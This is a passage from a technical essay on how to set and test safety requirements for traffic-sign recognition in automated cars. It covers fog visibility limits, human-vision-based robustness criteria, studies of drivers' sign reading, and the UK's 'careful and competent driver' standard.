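The same statistical reasoning applies to cameras and signs. Good results in clear weather don't show that a recogniser works in fog, so it has to be tested in fog. For a target error rate of 0.002, the same calculation requires about 1,840 approaches without an error. Patel and Jung also test their candidate thresholds in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, which keeps the chance of accepting a bad threshold at 5 per cent however many they try. The fog test would therefore start with the thinnest fog and stop at 73 m, even if the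 recogniser happened to pass at 60 m.

The measured percentages don't apply to cameras, because rain affects laser signals and camera images differently. The target limits false detections, but the dangerous error with a stop sign is missing it, and rejecting doubtful detections can only increase misses. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second target for missed objects.

### What the car does at the boundary

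ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify any part of the input range in which a component doesn't meet its safety requirements. Patel and Jung explain that the developers must report it to the team that develops the larger system. That team then has to make sure the car can detect when it has left the tolerated range and respond to it.

Cameras can estimate visibility themselves. *Automatic fog detection and estimation of visibility distance* describes a method for daytime fog that applies the standard fog model to the view from a moving car, and *Nighttime Visibility Analysis and Estimation Method in the Presence of Dense Fog* covers driving at night. Belaroussi and Gruyer, in *Road Sign-Aided Estimation of Visibility Conditions*, compare the traffic signs the camera detects with those in a digital map and infer the visibility from how the detector is known to behave in fog. This measures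 what matters most to a sign recogniser, but a branch in front of a sign could be mistaken for fog, and the method gives no estimate on a road without signs.

The car needs a margin for errors in these estimates. If its estimate can be 20 per cent too high, it should treat 103 m as the boundary so that the true value is at least 86 m. It should also wait for a clearly higher value, such as 120 m, before it returns to normal driving. Otherwise it could switch back and forth in patchy fog.

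Slowing down is the quickest response. Braking from 50 to 40 km/h at 3 m/s² takes about a second and lowers the minimum tolerated visibility from 86 to 59 m. Negru and Nedevschi's *Assisting Navigation in Homogenous Fog* describes a system that detects fog, estimates the visibility and recommends a maximum speed to the driver. An automated car could apply such a speed itself, though braking in fog increases the danger from traffic behind. If visibility is below 37 m, even 30 km/h would be too fast for the recogniser in the example.

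Handing over to a driver takes longer. If the driver needs 10 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 139 m in that time and may pass a stop sign. The car therefore has to slow down first, or begin the handover while conditions are still well inside the tolerated range.

A map can do part of the recogniser's task because fog doesn't affect it. If the recogniser misses 10 per cent of stop signs in fog and the map lacks 1 per cent of them, a car that stops whenever either the recogniser or the map shows one will miss 0.1 per cent, which meets the target of 0.2 per cent. This assumes that the two fail independently, which is plausible because a sign is no more likely to be missing from the map on a foggy day. The map can still be wrong at roadworks or where its entries are outdated.

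The car will sometimes fail to detect that it has left the range. If 1 per cent of encounters are in fog that is too thick, the car fails to detect this in 5 per cent of those cases, and the recogniser then misses one sign in ten, these failures cause 0.00005 missed signs per encounter. That is a small part of 0.002, but more than 12 times the limit of 4 × 10⁻⁶ derived earlier from the tolerated harm. With a limit that strict, the fog sensor needs its own safety requirement.

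## Using human vision to set the tolerated range

A tolerated range calculated from a permitted error rate is only as reliable as the estimates of tolerated harm and of other safeguards used to set that rate. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, base the range on human vision instead. They argue that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the machine's either. A carmaker could then find the limit for fog by showing people images of signs in fog, without estimating how often a missed sign injures someone.

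The idea began with *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, in which Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) added noise to a street photograph. According to a model of human vision, the noise was too weak for people to notice, but the detector YOLOv4 then mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the original. Fog and glare are visible, so the 2022 method also had to establish how much visible change people tolerate.

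### Visual change

The settings of an image effect are a poor measure of how much it disturbs a viewer. Raising the brightness by the same amount can reveal an object in a dark picture and wash it out in a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore define visual change by its effect on the viewer:

visual change = 0, if people can't see the change or it improves the image

visual change = 1 − VIF, in all other cases

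Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an established image-quality score. It is 1 for an unchanged image, 0 when no visual information survives, and above 1 when the change makes the image clearer. A separate score, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, identifies invisible changes.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, explain VIF as the information a person can extract from the changed image, divided by the information the same person can extract from the original. The score splits the image into patterns of different sizes and treats the eye as a source of random noise. For one such pattern, the information in bits is

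½ × log₂(1 + variance of the signal / variance of the noise)

If a sign's detail has 100 times the variance of the eye's noise, the eye receives 3.3 bits of information in clear air. Fog that leaves a quarter of the contrast reduces the variance to a sixteenth, or 6.25 times the noise, and the information to 1.4 bits. VIF is then 0.43 and the visual change is 0.57. If the camera also adds noise as strong as the eye's, only 1.0 bit remains and the visual change rises to 0.69.

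### Two requirements

Correctness-preservation requires the machine's accuracy over all images with a visual change up to a limit t_c to be at least as high as its accuracy on the original images. Testing this needs the correct label for every image.

Prediction-preservation requires the machine to keep the same answer, right or wrong, when an image is changed. Over all images with a visual change up to a limit t_p, the share of answers that stay the same must be at least as high as for the most lightly changed images. Testing this requires no labels, so a carmaker could do it with raw video from the road.

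A model can do well on one requirement and badly on the other. In tests with image compression, one of seven models had the second-smallest loss of accuracy but changed its answers more than any other. It got different images wrong before and after compression, which an accuracy score doesn't show.

Both requirements compare a machine with its own performance on clear images. A recogniser that reads 80 per cent of signs correctly in both clear air and fog preserves correctness, while one that falls from 99.9 to 99.5 per cent doesn't. The method therefore can't replace a permitted error rate, but can at most indicate the range of conditions over which that rate should apply.

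### The experiment with cars

Hu and colleagues used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to choose their image changes. Of its 1,470 entries, 954 described effects that can appear in a single image. Two software libraries offered 50 image effects, of which 45 matched an entry and 31 could vary continuously. The team kept one effect per entry, which left eight: colour shift, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

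About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain. The participant then chose "car" or "not car". The team used 1,000 pairs of original and changed images for each effect, and five people judged each image. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The team collected 40,000 answers each for changed and original photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. They repeated part of the experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures 32 pixels wide.

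To find the limits, the team sorted the answers by visual change, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. They then used a statistical test to look for the point where people's accuracy or consistency dropped significantly.

| Image change | ImageNet, correctness | ImageNet, prediction | CIFAR-10, correctness | CIFAR-10, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | not tested | not tested |
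| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not tested | not tested |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.)

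The limit of 0.84 for frost means that people's accuracy did not drop significantly until only 16 per cent of the visual information was left. For blur, it did not drop significantly until only 2 per cent was left. Such high limits are plausible for cars, because a car's outline is still visible under blur that would make a 3 indistinguishable from an 8. The blur limit for speed-limit signs would have to be much lower.

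The limits also depend on image size. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, the correctness limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 for frost and from 0.94 to 0.60 for compression. A stop sign 46 m away is only about 20 pixels wide, so limits measured on large photographs probably overstate what people tolerate in distant signs. Hu and colleagues warn against reusing limits for a different kind of image.

The contrast limits look unstable. On ImageNet, people apparently began to change their answers at a visual change of 0.28, yet their accuracy did not drop until 0.77. That could happen if as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy dropped before people began to change their answers. Chance may explain both results, but the limits were published without the margins of error needed to check.

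### Why no model passed

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers on recognising cars, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. This did not surprise them, because nobody had trained the models on the full range of changes that people tolerate. The arithmetic of the test suggests another explanation.

For each model, the test draws 200 batches of 50 images and calculates the average drop in accuracy D between original and changed images, together with its uncertainty σ. The model passes if

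D + 1.645 × σ ≤ 0

Gaussian noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50 from 99.53 to 99.08 per cent, so D is 0.0045. σ is 0.0061, which makes the sum 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145. The model fails because the sum is above zero. It also fails on prediction-preservation, where the sum is 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085.

With a σ of 0.0061, a model could pass only if it were a full percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, but a model that starts at 99.53 per cent can gain at most 0.47 points. Making no errors on the noisy images would reduce σ to about 0.0036, if the model's errors vary in the usual way, but the required gain would still be 1.645 × 0.0036 = 0.0059, or 0.59 points. At this sample size, no model near 99.5 per cent accuracy on clean images could have passed, though one with more errors on clean images could have, because it had more room to improve.

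More batches wouldn't help, since σ describes how much one batch differs from another. Larger batches would reduce σ. By the usual formula for independent images, a batch needs at least 570 images before a model with 99.53 per cent accuracy on clean images and none wrong on noisy ones can pass. (The same formula gives ResNet50 a σ of about 0.017 for batches of 50, so the published 0.0061 is, if anything, generous.)

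The requirement allows no drop in accuracy, but a model that is equally accurate on noisy and clean images will still show a small apparent gain or loss by chance. Such a model passes only about 1 test in 20, however many images are used. Allowing a small drop would solve this. If the requirement allowed half a percentage point, a model with 99.5 per cent accuracy and no real drop would pass 19 times in 20, given about 4,300 independent images of each kind.

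The failures on CIFAR-10 are more informative. Accuracy there fell by 0.8 to 8 points, and one model dropped from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent when the contrast changed. On ImageNet, accuracy fell for all 24 combinations of model and image change, so the falls are probably real, but none was much larger than half a point. Hu and colleagues also rank the models and report that their ranking reveals weaknesses that existing benchmarks miss. The ImageNet models often differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, well below the uncertainty of 0.6 points for ResNet50, so their order could easily change in a second test.

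The method also assumes that people are unaffected by a visual change until the data prove a drop in performance, but that a machine is affected until the data rule one out. It tests people on each interval of visual change separately but averages a machine's results over the whole range. Good results on lightly changed images can therefore mask a classifier's failures near the limit.

### A limit that moves with the number of participants

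Small differences are statistically detectable only in large samples, so the visual change at which a drop in accuracy becomes significant depends on how many people took part. Suppose people's true accuracy is 95 per cent on clean images, 94.8 per cent at a visual change below 0.5, 94.5 per cent between 0.5 and 0.6, 93.5 per cent between 0.6 and 0.7, and 89 per cent between 0.7 and 0.8. The table shows where the limit would fall under a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level if the observed accuracies matched these invented ones.

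| Answers in each interval | Smallest significant drop | Tolerated limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.5 |

People's eyesight is the same in all three rows. With still more answers, the test would detect even the 0.2-point drop below 0.5, and the tolerated range would shrink further. A carmaker could make its requirement easier by paying for more participants, and a small study would produce a range in which people do noticeably worse than on clean images.

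Hu and colleagues had 5,000 answers per image change. With 20 intervals, for instance, each would have 250 answers. The effective number is smaller because five people judged each picture, and a confusing picture tends to mislead several of them. The description of the test adds to the doubt because, as printed, the test selects the first interval with a probability of 0.05 or more, which under the usual convention would mean an interval without a significant drop.

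The team checked whether the results depended on the choice of images. In two random subsets, each with 60 per cent of the images, the curves of human accuracy agreed with the curve for the full set. But each subset is part of the full set, and any two subsets of that size share at least a fifth of all the images, so some agreement was certain. The team also counted curves as agreeing if their confidence intervals overlapped, which is more likely with small samples because their intervals are wider. The check supports the general shape of the curves, but it is little evidence of whether the 0.84 figure would hold with ten times as many participants.

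A better rule would fix the tolerable drop in advance, say 2 percentage points, and find the amount of visual change at which people's accuracy falls by that much. More participants would then make the limit more precise without systematically shifting it. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) applies this kind of rule to machines. Engineers choose two performance thresholds, and the method calculates the distance up to which a detector meets them. They can lower the thresholds for emergency braking, where detecting a pedestrian early is more useful than waiting to be certain. Choosing the thresholds is a judgement about safety, which a significance test leaves implicit in the sample size.

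### An opaque branch

VIF suits changes that weaken the image locally and add random noise. Fog, veiling glare and sensor noise roughly fit that description. A branch fits it less well, because it hides part of the sign completely and replaces it with its own pattern.

Software can still calculate a score for a sign behind a branch, but the score has little to do with whether anyone can read the sign. The narrow strip described earlier covers 4 per cent of a speed-limit sign and hides the left side of the 8. If the visual information were spread evenly over the face, the visual change would be about 0.04, far inside every limit in the table of human results. Yet neither a person nor a machine could tell the 80 from a 30. Hiding the whole red rim would give a visual change of 0.36 and leave the number readable.

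Measuring a separate limit for branches wouldn't solve this, because it would again average harmless positions with the few that hide the decisive digit. The 2020 position paper already listed shadows over part of an object as an open question. Shen and colleagues restrict their version to pixel-level changes. They mention that newer scores calculated by neural networks might cover more kinds of change, but caution that which changes these scores cover may depend unpredictably on their training data. For occlusion, it seems simpler to skip the score, record which strokes of the sign are hidden, and ask people to read what is left.

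### From one limit to whole curves

Shen and colleagues, including most of those who proposed the original method, have since replaced the single limit with the full curve of accuracy against visual change. They tested 14 image changes by asking 7,718 participants to choose among 16 kinds of object, again after 200 milliseconds. Robustness is the area under the curve, which is the average accuracy across all levels of visual change from 0 to 1, weighted equally. This avoids the problem of the limit moving with sample size, because a larger sample makes the area more certain without systematically raising or lowering it.

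To compare a model with people, they calculate

human-relative robustness = 1 − (area by which people lead the model / area under the human curve)

A value of 1 means that the model is at least as accurate as people at every level. With glass blur, which distorts a picture like frosted glass, an ordinary ResNet50 had an average accuracy of 46.8 per cent and scored 0.57, which implies that people averaged about 82 per cent. After further training on about 12,000 images with continuously varied changes, its average accuracy rose to 64.7 per cent and its score to 0.77. Hu and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that training over the whole range might help machines meet the requirements, and here it helped considerably but left a wide gap.

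None of the 21 models matched human accuracy over the full range of Gaussian noise, though three gave answers at least as consistent as people's. Those three were more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85. The gap between models and people was largest for blur, which is a concern for recognizing small, distant signs.

The study also found that ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark with five fixed levels per effect, covered between 33 and 59 per cent of the range of visual change for the nine effects compared. Its noise images included almost no mild cases, so two models had nearly the same accuracy on the benchmark even though they performed differently over the full range.

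Equal weights are convenient for comparing models but unsuitable for a safety requirement. Mild haze is far more common on the road than fog that hides nearly everything. Shen and colleagues say users can choose other weights, but the result is still an average, and a carmaker needs to know the error rate in the thickest fog in which the car will drive.

### Finding the sign as well as naming it

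The original experiment tested only classification, whereas a car also has to find the sign. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extend the method to detection by splitting it in two:

precision of detection = precision of finding × precision of naming what was found

People find signs and name them as separate tasks, each with its own time limit, so researchers can reuse the results when they study a further task such as tracing an object's outline. The team says this cuts experiment time by up to 33 per cent. If people tolerated a visual change of 0.8 when finding signs and 0.6 when naming them, the limit for the combined task would be 0.6. A machine that meets the requirements for both separate tasks also meets the combined requirement, though it might meet the combined requirement while failing one of the separate ones.

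Scoring detection and classification separately can show which one needs work. Two person detectors had the same overall score, 0.39. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they met the human-based requirements, one scored 0.77 for finding people and 0.84 for classifying them, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. A carmaker could use similar scores for signs to decide whether to improve the detector or the classifier for fog.

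The extension keeps the significance test but depends on the data in another way. According to the project's page *Reliability Requirements*, the researchers test precision and recall at several points on the precision-recall curve and keep the smaller range at each point. They then take the limit for the whole curve from the point with the most human answers, which may not be the point where a car would operate.

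Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components*, address how to use such evidence. They extend AMLAS, a procedure for building safety arguments about machine learning, to cover changes in the environment such as frost or dimmer light. They require performance to remain "reasonably unaffected", which allows a small drop that the 2022 test did not.

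### What an experiment with signs would need

The published human limits cover cars, people and everyday objects, and fog is not one of the eight original image changes. A carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with traffic signs and change several parts of the experimental design.

Participants would need many answers to choose from. With only "car" and "not car", a guess is right half the time. If people recognise 90 per cent of the images and guess the rest, their accuracy is 95 per cent, and a fall in recognition to 86 per cent lowers it by only 2 points. With the 43 classes of the German benchmark, a random guess is right about once in 43 times, so the same fall would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. The choices must include the signs that people and machines are likely to confuse, such as 30 and 80, as well as "unreadable", so that participants don't have to guess a hidden digit.

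Participants and machine should also watch the same video, rather than still images, and answer by the reading distance. A driver at 50 km/h has almost four seconds, not 200 milliseconds, between 100 m and 46 m from a stop sign, and sees the sign grow. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* describes an approach to an altered stop sign in severe sun glare in which the detector failed to give consistent readings at the distances where the car needed them. The detector might still have passed a test on a single image from that approach.

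Finally, the fog should be real, with its visibility recorded in metres. This would give a limit such as "people read this sign reliably down to 70 m of visibility", which a car can compare with its own estimate of visibility. If engineers still want to calculate visual change, they should use the cropped sign, because in a full camera frame the score mostly reflects the road and the sky.

An experiment of this kind would need no more answers than the 80,000 that Hu and colleagues collected on ImageNet in their 2022 experiment. Measuring an error rate of about 2 per cent to within 1 percentage point takes about 750 independent answers, so testing ten easily confused signs at five levels of visibility would take 37,500. Showing that people misread fewer than 1 sign in 500 would take at least 1,500 answers for each sign and visibility level, or 75,000 in all, and more if anyone made a mistake.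 Filming would be harder, because 750 people's answers about one video would show little about how well people read other signs of the same type. The researchers would need clear and foggy recordings of many different signs, along with a control video of each approach in which people can read the sign without difficulty.

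## Which human performance should be the standard

The result of an experiment on reading signs in fog depends heavily on who takes part and what they have to do. People name about 99 signs in 100 correctly when they see them on a screen, but only about one driver in four on a Swedish road could recall a pedestrian-crossing sign a minute after passing it. A carmaker that wants to match "human performance" therefore has to specify which people and which task it means.

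### People and networks on the same signs

*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) compared people with programs that reached the final of a competition to classify the 12,630 test images of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. The human participants saw each cropped sign in three versions (as recorded, enlarged, and enlarged with more contrast) and clicked on the matching class.

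In the first experiment, 32 people split the test images, about 400 each, and together named 98.84 per cent correctly. Some of them may have had harder images than others, so the researchers also had one person classify the whole test set. They chose the best of eight people tested on the same 500 images from another part of the collection. That person worked over several sessions and named 99.22 per cent correctly.

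Retesting the winner on new images was important because the best score in a group is partly luck. If 32 equally skilled people each classify 400 images with a true accuracy of 98.84 per cent, there is about a five-in-six chance that at least one of them will make no more than one mistake and so score at least 99.75 per cent.

The winning program, a committee of neural networks, reached 99.46 per cent accuracy. The best person beat all the other programs, including a single neural network at 98.31 per cent. The committee misread about 68 images, the best person 99, and the 32 people together 147. Stallkamp and colleagues found the committee's lead over the best person statistically significant, but their significance test treats the images as independent. Each physical sign supplied 30 images, so the test set shows only about 420 different signs, and the committee's lead of about 30 images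 is roughly the number of images of one sign.

| Group of signs | Committee of networks | Best person | Average of 32 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 99.47% | 98.32% | 97.63% |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93% | 99.87% | 99.93% |
| End of a restriction | 99.72% | 98.89% | 98.89% |
| Mandatory signs | 99.89% | 100% | 99.72% |
| Danger warnings | 99.07% | 99.21% | 98.67% |
| Signs with a unique design | 99.22% | 100% | 100% |

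More than 70 per cent of the best person's errors were on speed-limit signs, mainly because the digits were too small to tell apart. Most of the other errors were on danger warnings with similar pictograms, such as a winding road and a leaping deer. This person made no errors on images more than 45 pixels across.

A single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign caused more than 15 per cent of the committee's errors. The committee misread about half the pictures of this sign, the ones so overexposed that the yellow centre had almost disappeared, whereas people recognise the sign by its shape. It also misread a few signs that people read easily despite reflections or graffiti.

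### What drivers notice and remember

These scores are weak evidence of how well people recognize signs while driving. Somebody had already found each sign for the participants, and software had enlarged it and improved its contrast. The paper describes no time limit, and the camera recorded all the signs in daytime. In other respects the task was harder than recognizing signs while driving, because participants saw one frame without the road around it, often with camera faults that drivers never see.

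In *Traffic Control Device Conspicuity*, Inman, Balk and Perez (2013) had drivers follow a 55 km route in the United States while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, and asked them to identify selected signs about two seconds after passing them. Drivers glanced at only about 20 per cent of the speed-limit signs, yet they knew the limit about 80 per cent of the time, whether or not they had looked. They identified warning signs about as often as speed limits when they had looked at them, but only 37 per cent of the time when they hadn't. This is probably because drivers often know the speed limit already or can guess it from the type of road, whereas a warning is harder to guess.

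What a sign means to drivers also affects whether they remember it. Inman and colleagues summarise a Swedish experiment in which Johansson and Backlund stopped more than 5,000 drivers 60 to 70 seconds after they passed a sign. Of those who had passed a speed-limit sign, 76 per cent recalled it, compared with 62 per cent for an animal warning and 26 per cent for a pedestrian-crossing sign. Some drivers who did not recall a sign may have seen it and forgotten it. A later study by Luoma asked drivers immediately after they passed a sign. All of them had looked at the speed-limit sign and recalled it, but none recalled the pedestrian-crossing sign, although about a fifth had looked straight at it.

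The instructions given to drivers also make a large difference. In an Australian experiment from the same summary, Cole and Hughes placed plain disks along a road. Drivers told to mention anything that caught their attention reported 20 per cent of the disks, while drivers told to look for the disks reported 63 per cent. A standard based on human performance could therefore triple if the drivers tested are told to look for signs.

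Drivers' recall of signs is also a poor measure of whether they obey them. In an earlier eye-tracking study, drivers didn't look directly at about 10 per cent of traffic lights, but the study reported no red-light violations. Inman and colleagues suggest that drivers either interpreted these lights without looking directly at them or relied on other cues, such as the behaviour of other vehicles.

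### Age, darkness and glare

People who see equally well by day can differ considerably at night. Sivak, Olson and Pastalan (1979), in *Effect of Driver's Age on Nighttime Legibility of Highway Signs*, compared 12 people under 25 with 12 over 61 who had done equally well in a bright-light eye test. From a slow car with low-beam headlamps, both groups reported which way a letter E on a roadside sign was facing. The older group's average reading distance was 65 to 77 per cent of the younger group's, depending on the sign's materials. If a younger driver can just read a stop sign at 60 m, an older one would have to come within about 39 to 46 m. At 50 km/h, that distance is at best just enough for comfortable braking.

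Neither the bright-light test nor a second test in dim light predicted who would read the letter from farther away, though a study of 24 people could easily miss a moderate link. Sivak and colleagues question whether standard eye tests are relevant to reading signs at night. If those tests aren't relevant, specifying a driver with "normal eyesight" wouldn't be enough to define the standard.

Headlamp glare widens the gap between age groups. Schieber and Kline showed people simulated symbol signs at daytime and night-time brightness, and then at night with glare equivalent to the headlamps of an approaching car 30 m away. Glare shortened the distance at which people aged 65 to 79 could read the signs, but had no such effect on those aged 18 to 25 or 40 to 55. *Legibility of Traffic Sign Text and Symbols* (1999) describes a day and night driving experiment with 10 young, healthy people. A standard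 based on such a group would reflect better eyesight than many drivers have.

None of these experiments tested signs in fog or against a low sun. Their results and those from the German benchmark show that "human performance" varies widely with the task.

| Task | Share of successes |
|---|---|
| Report which way a letter faces at night, answering only when sure | 99.5% |
| Name a cropped sign on a screen | 98.8% |
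| Know the speed limit two seconds after passing the sign | about 80% |
| Recall a speed-limit sign a minute later | 76% |
| Recall a pedestrian-crossing sign a minute later | 26% |
| Glance at a speed-limit sign | about 20% |

The first figure is so high because participants could wait until they were close enough to be sure. A recogniser that can abstain and try again in a later frame has the same advantage, so a fair comparison has to let both the participants and the recogniser wait, or neither.

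### Five possible standards

The main argument for using the average driver as the standard is that a car that does better reduces harm as soon as it replaces average driving. The objection is that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose drivers are attentive at 90 per cent of stop signs and miss 1 in 1,000 of those, but are distracted at the other 10 per cent and miss 1 in 50. With these invented figures, drivers miss an average of 2.9 signs per 1,000, and 69 per cent of the misses happen when they are distracted. A machine that is never distracted could match this average and still miss almost three times as many signs as an attentive person.

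An attentive driver is a closer match for a system that monitors the road continuously, and researchers can measure an attentive driver's performance by telling participants to watch for signs. But attention alone doesn't define the standard, since an attentive 70-year-old may read a sign at night much later than an attentive 20-year-old, and an attentive driver can still be going too fast for the fog.

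Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft of this statement, published for consultation in June. It sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers and adds ten principles. One requires a vehicle to adapt its driving to the weather, and another requires it to drive itself only within the limits of its design. Under a third, data on human drivers used for comparison should come from comparable places and circumstances and represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. For a sign in fog, the comparison would therefore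 be with sober, attentive drivers in similar fog. The statement had not taken effect by October 2026. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), the department still had to analyse the consultation responses, and Parliament must approve the final text.

This standard covers the choice of speed as well as eyesight, but nobody has measured how many signs such a driver misses. A call for evidence in 2025 produced no clear definition, so the department describes the driver through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has a more measurable definition for automated lane-keeping systems: a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. A carmaker could invite people of that standard to drive past signs in fog and count the signs they miss.

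Some people want automated cars to match the best human drivers. All cars in a fleet can run the same software, so there is little reason to reproduce the spread of human ability. But who is best depends on the task. The person with the best overall score in the German test did slightly worse than average on one group of prohibitory signs. Testing more people would also tend to raise the standard, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who reads signs better.

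Positive risk balance compares total harm with and without automated cars, so it needs no model driver. The Act's second aim is a standard of this kind. Such a standard includes harm that a sign-reading test would not show, such as a collision behind a car that brakes for a misread sign. However, total harm can fall while some people become worse off. If injuries fall from 100 to 80 a year, the balance is positive even if pedestrian injuries within those totals rise from 20 to 25. The draft principles therefore also rule out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users.

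Collision figures also become available too late to help with a first approval. The Department for Transport gives this as one reason for not setting a numerical target, along with the small scale of British trials. It cites research by Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, which reports 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The department cautions that the results come from one operator and may not apply to others or to Britain. The totals also don't separate fog from clear weather, so they don't show how well the cars read signs in fog.

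### When people can't read the sign either

In dense fog, a recogniser that performs as well as people can still be dangerous. When visibility is 40 m, a stop sign seen from 46 m away keeps only about 3 per cent of its contrast. Drivers approaching at 50 km/h would probably not read it in time. A recogniser that also failed to read it would match human performance, but the car would enter the junction without stopping, which the safety requirement should prevent.

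One reply is that a careful driver wouldn't be travelling at 50 km/h. At 30 km/h, the example recogniser from the section on tolerated ranges, which needs 20 per cent of the contrast, could cope with 37 m of visibility. Comparing the car with a driver who slows down therefore removes much of the problem, but not all of it, because even careful drivers sometimes misjudge fog and injure people as a result.

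It seems safer to use human performance only to tighten the permitted error rate. Suppose that rate is 0.002, or 1 sign in 500. If careful drivers miss 1 sign in 100 in a certain fog, that fog is still outside the tolerated range for a car that misses 1 in 200, even though the car does better than the drivers. If careful drivers miss only 1 in 5,000, the carmaker should aim for that rate where it can measure one so low. Matching people would also be too modest a goal for a car with an accurate map.

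### The sign or the whole approach

Drivers often know the speed limit without looking at the sign, so comparing sign reading alone leaves out much of what people do. They also decide how fast to go and whether to drive at all. In the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), based on six workshops with 84 people, rural drivers counted the decision to stay at home in poor conditions as part of competent driving.

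A fairer comparison is whether the person and the car, each using everything available to them, stop at the line or keep to the limit. But a car with a good map can do well on this measure even if its recogniser is weak. The car described earlier, whose recogniser misses 10 per cent of stop signs in fog, misses only 1 in 1,000 with its map. If careful drivers also fail to stop at 1 in 1,000, the car matches them. Yet at roadworks, where the map may show none of the temporary signs, it would miss 1 in 10.

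Carmakers therefore need both levels. They can compare the car's behaviour with that of careful drivers, then work out what the recogniser must achieve and set a separate limit for places where the map can't help. Human guesses are a poor model for those places. People knew most speed limits without looking but did badly on warnings, and a temporary limit at roadworks is also hard to guess from the road.

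### Equal error rates, different errors

Two readers can make the same number of mistakes but differ greatly in how dangerous those mistakes are. At the accuracies measured in the German test, the committee would make 53 errors on 10,000 speed limit signs and 78 on 10,000 signs with a unique design. The best person would make 168 errors on the speed limits and none on the unique signs. The committee therefore makes fewer errors in total, 131 to 168. But if an error on a unique sign counts one and a half times as much as one on a speed limit, the committee's total rises to 170 while the person's stays at 168, so the person does better.

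Unfamiliar errors may also be harder for other people to handle. Drivers expect others to miss a sign behind a tree, but they probably don't expect a car to miss one in plain view because the sign's yellow centre is overexposed in the camera image. A driver supervising the car has the same problem, since they have no reason to be especially alert when a sign looks easy to read.

Machines also avoid many human errors, so banning every new kind of mistake would rule out a system that prevents far more harm than it causes. This is a good argument against requiring machines to fail only where people do, but it doesn't justify using one average. A carmaker can compare people and the machine separately on each dangerous confusion, such as reading a 30 sign as 80, and weight the results by the likely harm.

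### One model in every car

Different drivers tend to miss different signs, but cars with the same cameras and software are likely to miss the same sign whenever the view is similar. Suppose 500 cars a day pass each of 1,000 stop signs, and 0.2 per cent of these encounters end in a miss, which makes 1,000 misses a day. If the misses are random, each junction has about one a day. If the fleet instead misses the same two signs every time, those two junctions have 500 misses a day each and the others have none.

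The error rate is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of collisions if the junctions have similar traffic. Under the earlier assumptions (a crossing car is close enough to hit in 5 per cent of cases, and the safeguards fail in 10 per cent), that number is 5 a day. But in the second case all of them happen at two junctions, so the people who live there bear the entire risk, however low the fleet's average is. A software update could also create a new error of this kind in every car overnight.

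The best argument in the fleet's favour is that repeated errors are easier to find and correct than scattered ones. Once the operator notices the two signs where the errors recur, it can add them to the map, and every car benefits the same day. Nobody can correct the lapses of 500 separate drivers so quickly. Respondents to the British call for evidence listed sharing lessons across a fleet as a desirable behaviour for automated cars. The department left it out of the principles because the conditions of a vehicle's authorisation can require it instead.

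The reply depends on somebody noticing the missed signs, which may take a map, another sensor or a near-collision. Human errors aren't fully independent either, because a branch can hide a sign from everyone. But the cars in a fleet also share errors that human drivers don't, so the fleet's test should count different signs as well as encounters. For a target of 0.002, the 1,500 encounters without a failure would have to be with 1,500 different signs.

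### The cost of waiting and what people accept

Delaying an imperfect system can also lead to injuries. In an invented example, human drivers cause 1,000 serious injuries a year on trips that automated cars could take over, and the current system would cause 800. Waiting three years for a system that would cause 500 would mean 600 more injuries than releasing the current one now and replacing it later. This assumes that the early release doesn't delay the better system, for instance by causing a scandal. The Department for Transport makes a similar argument against setting the standard above "careful and competent". It expects extra requirements to delay the vehicles and their safety benefits, but doesn't estimate the length of the delay or the number of injuries.

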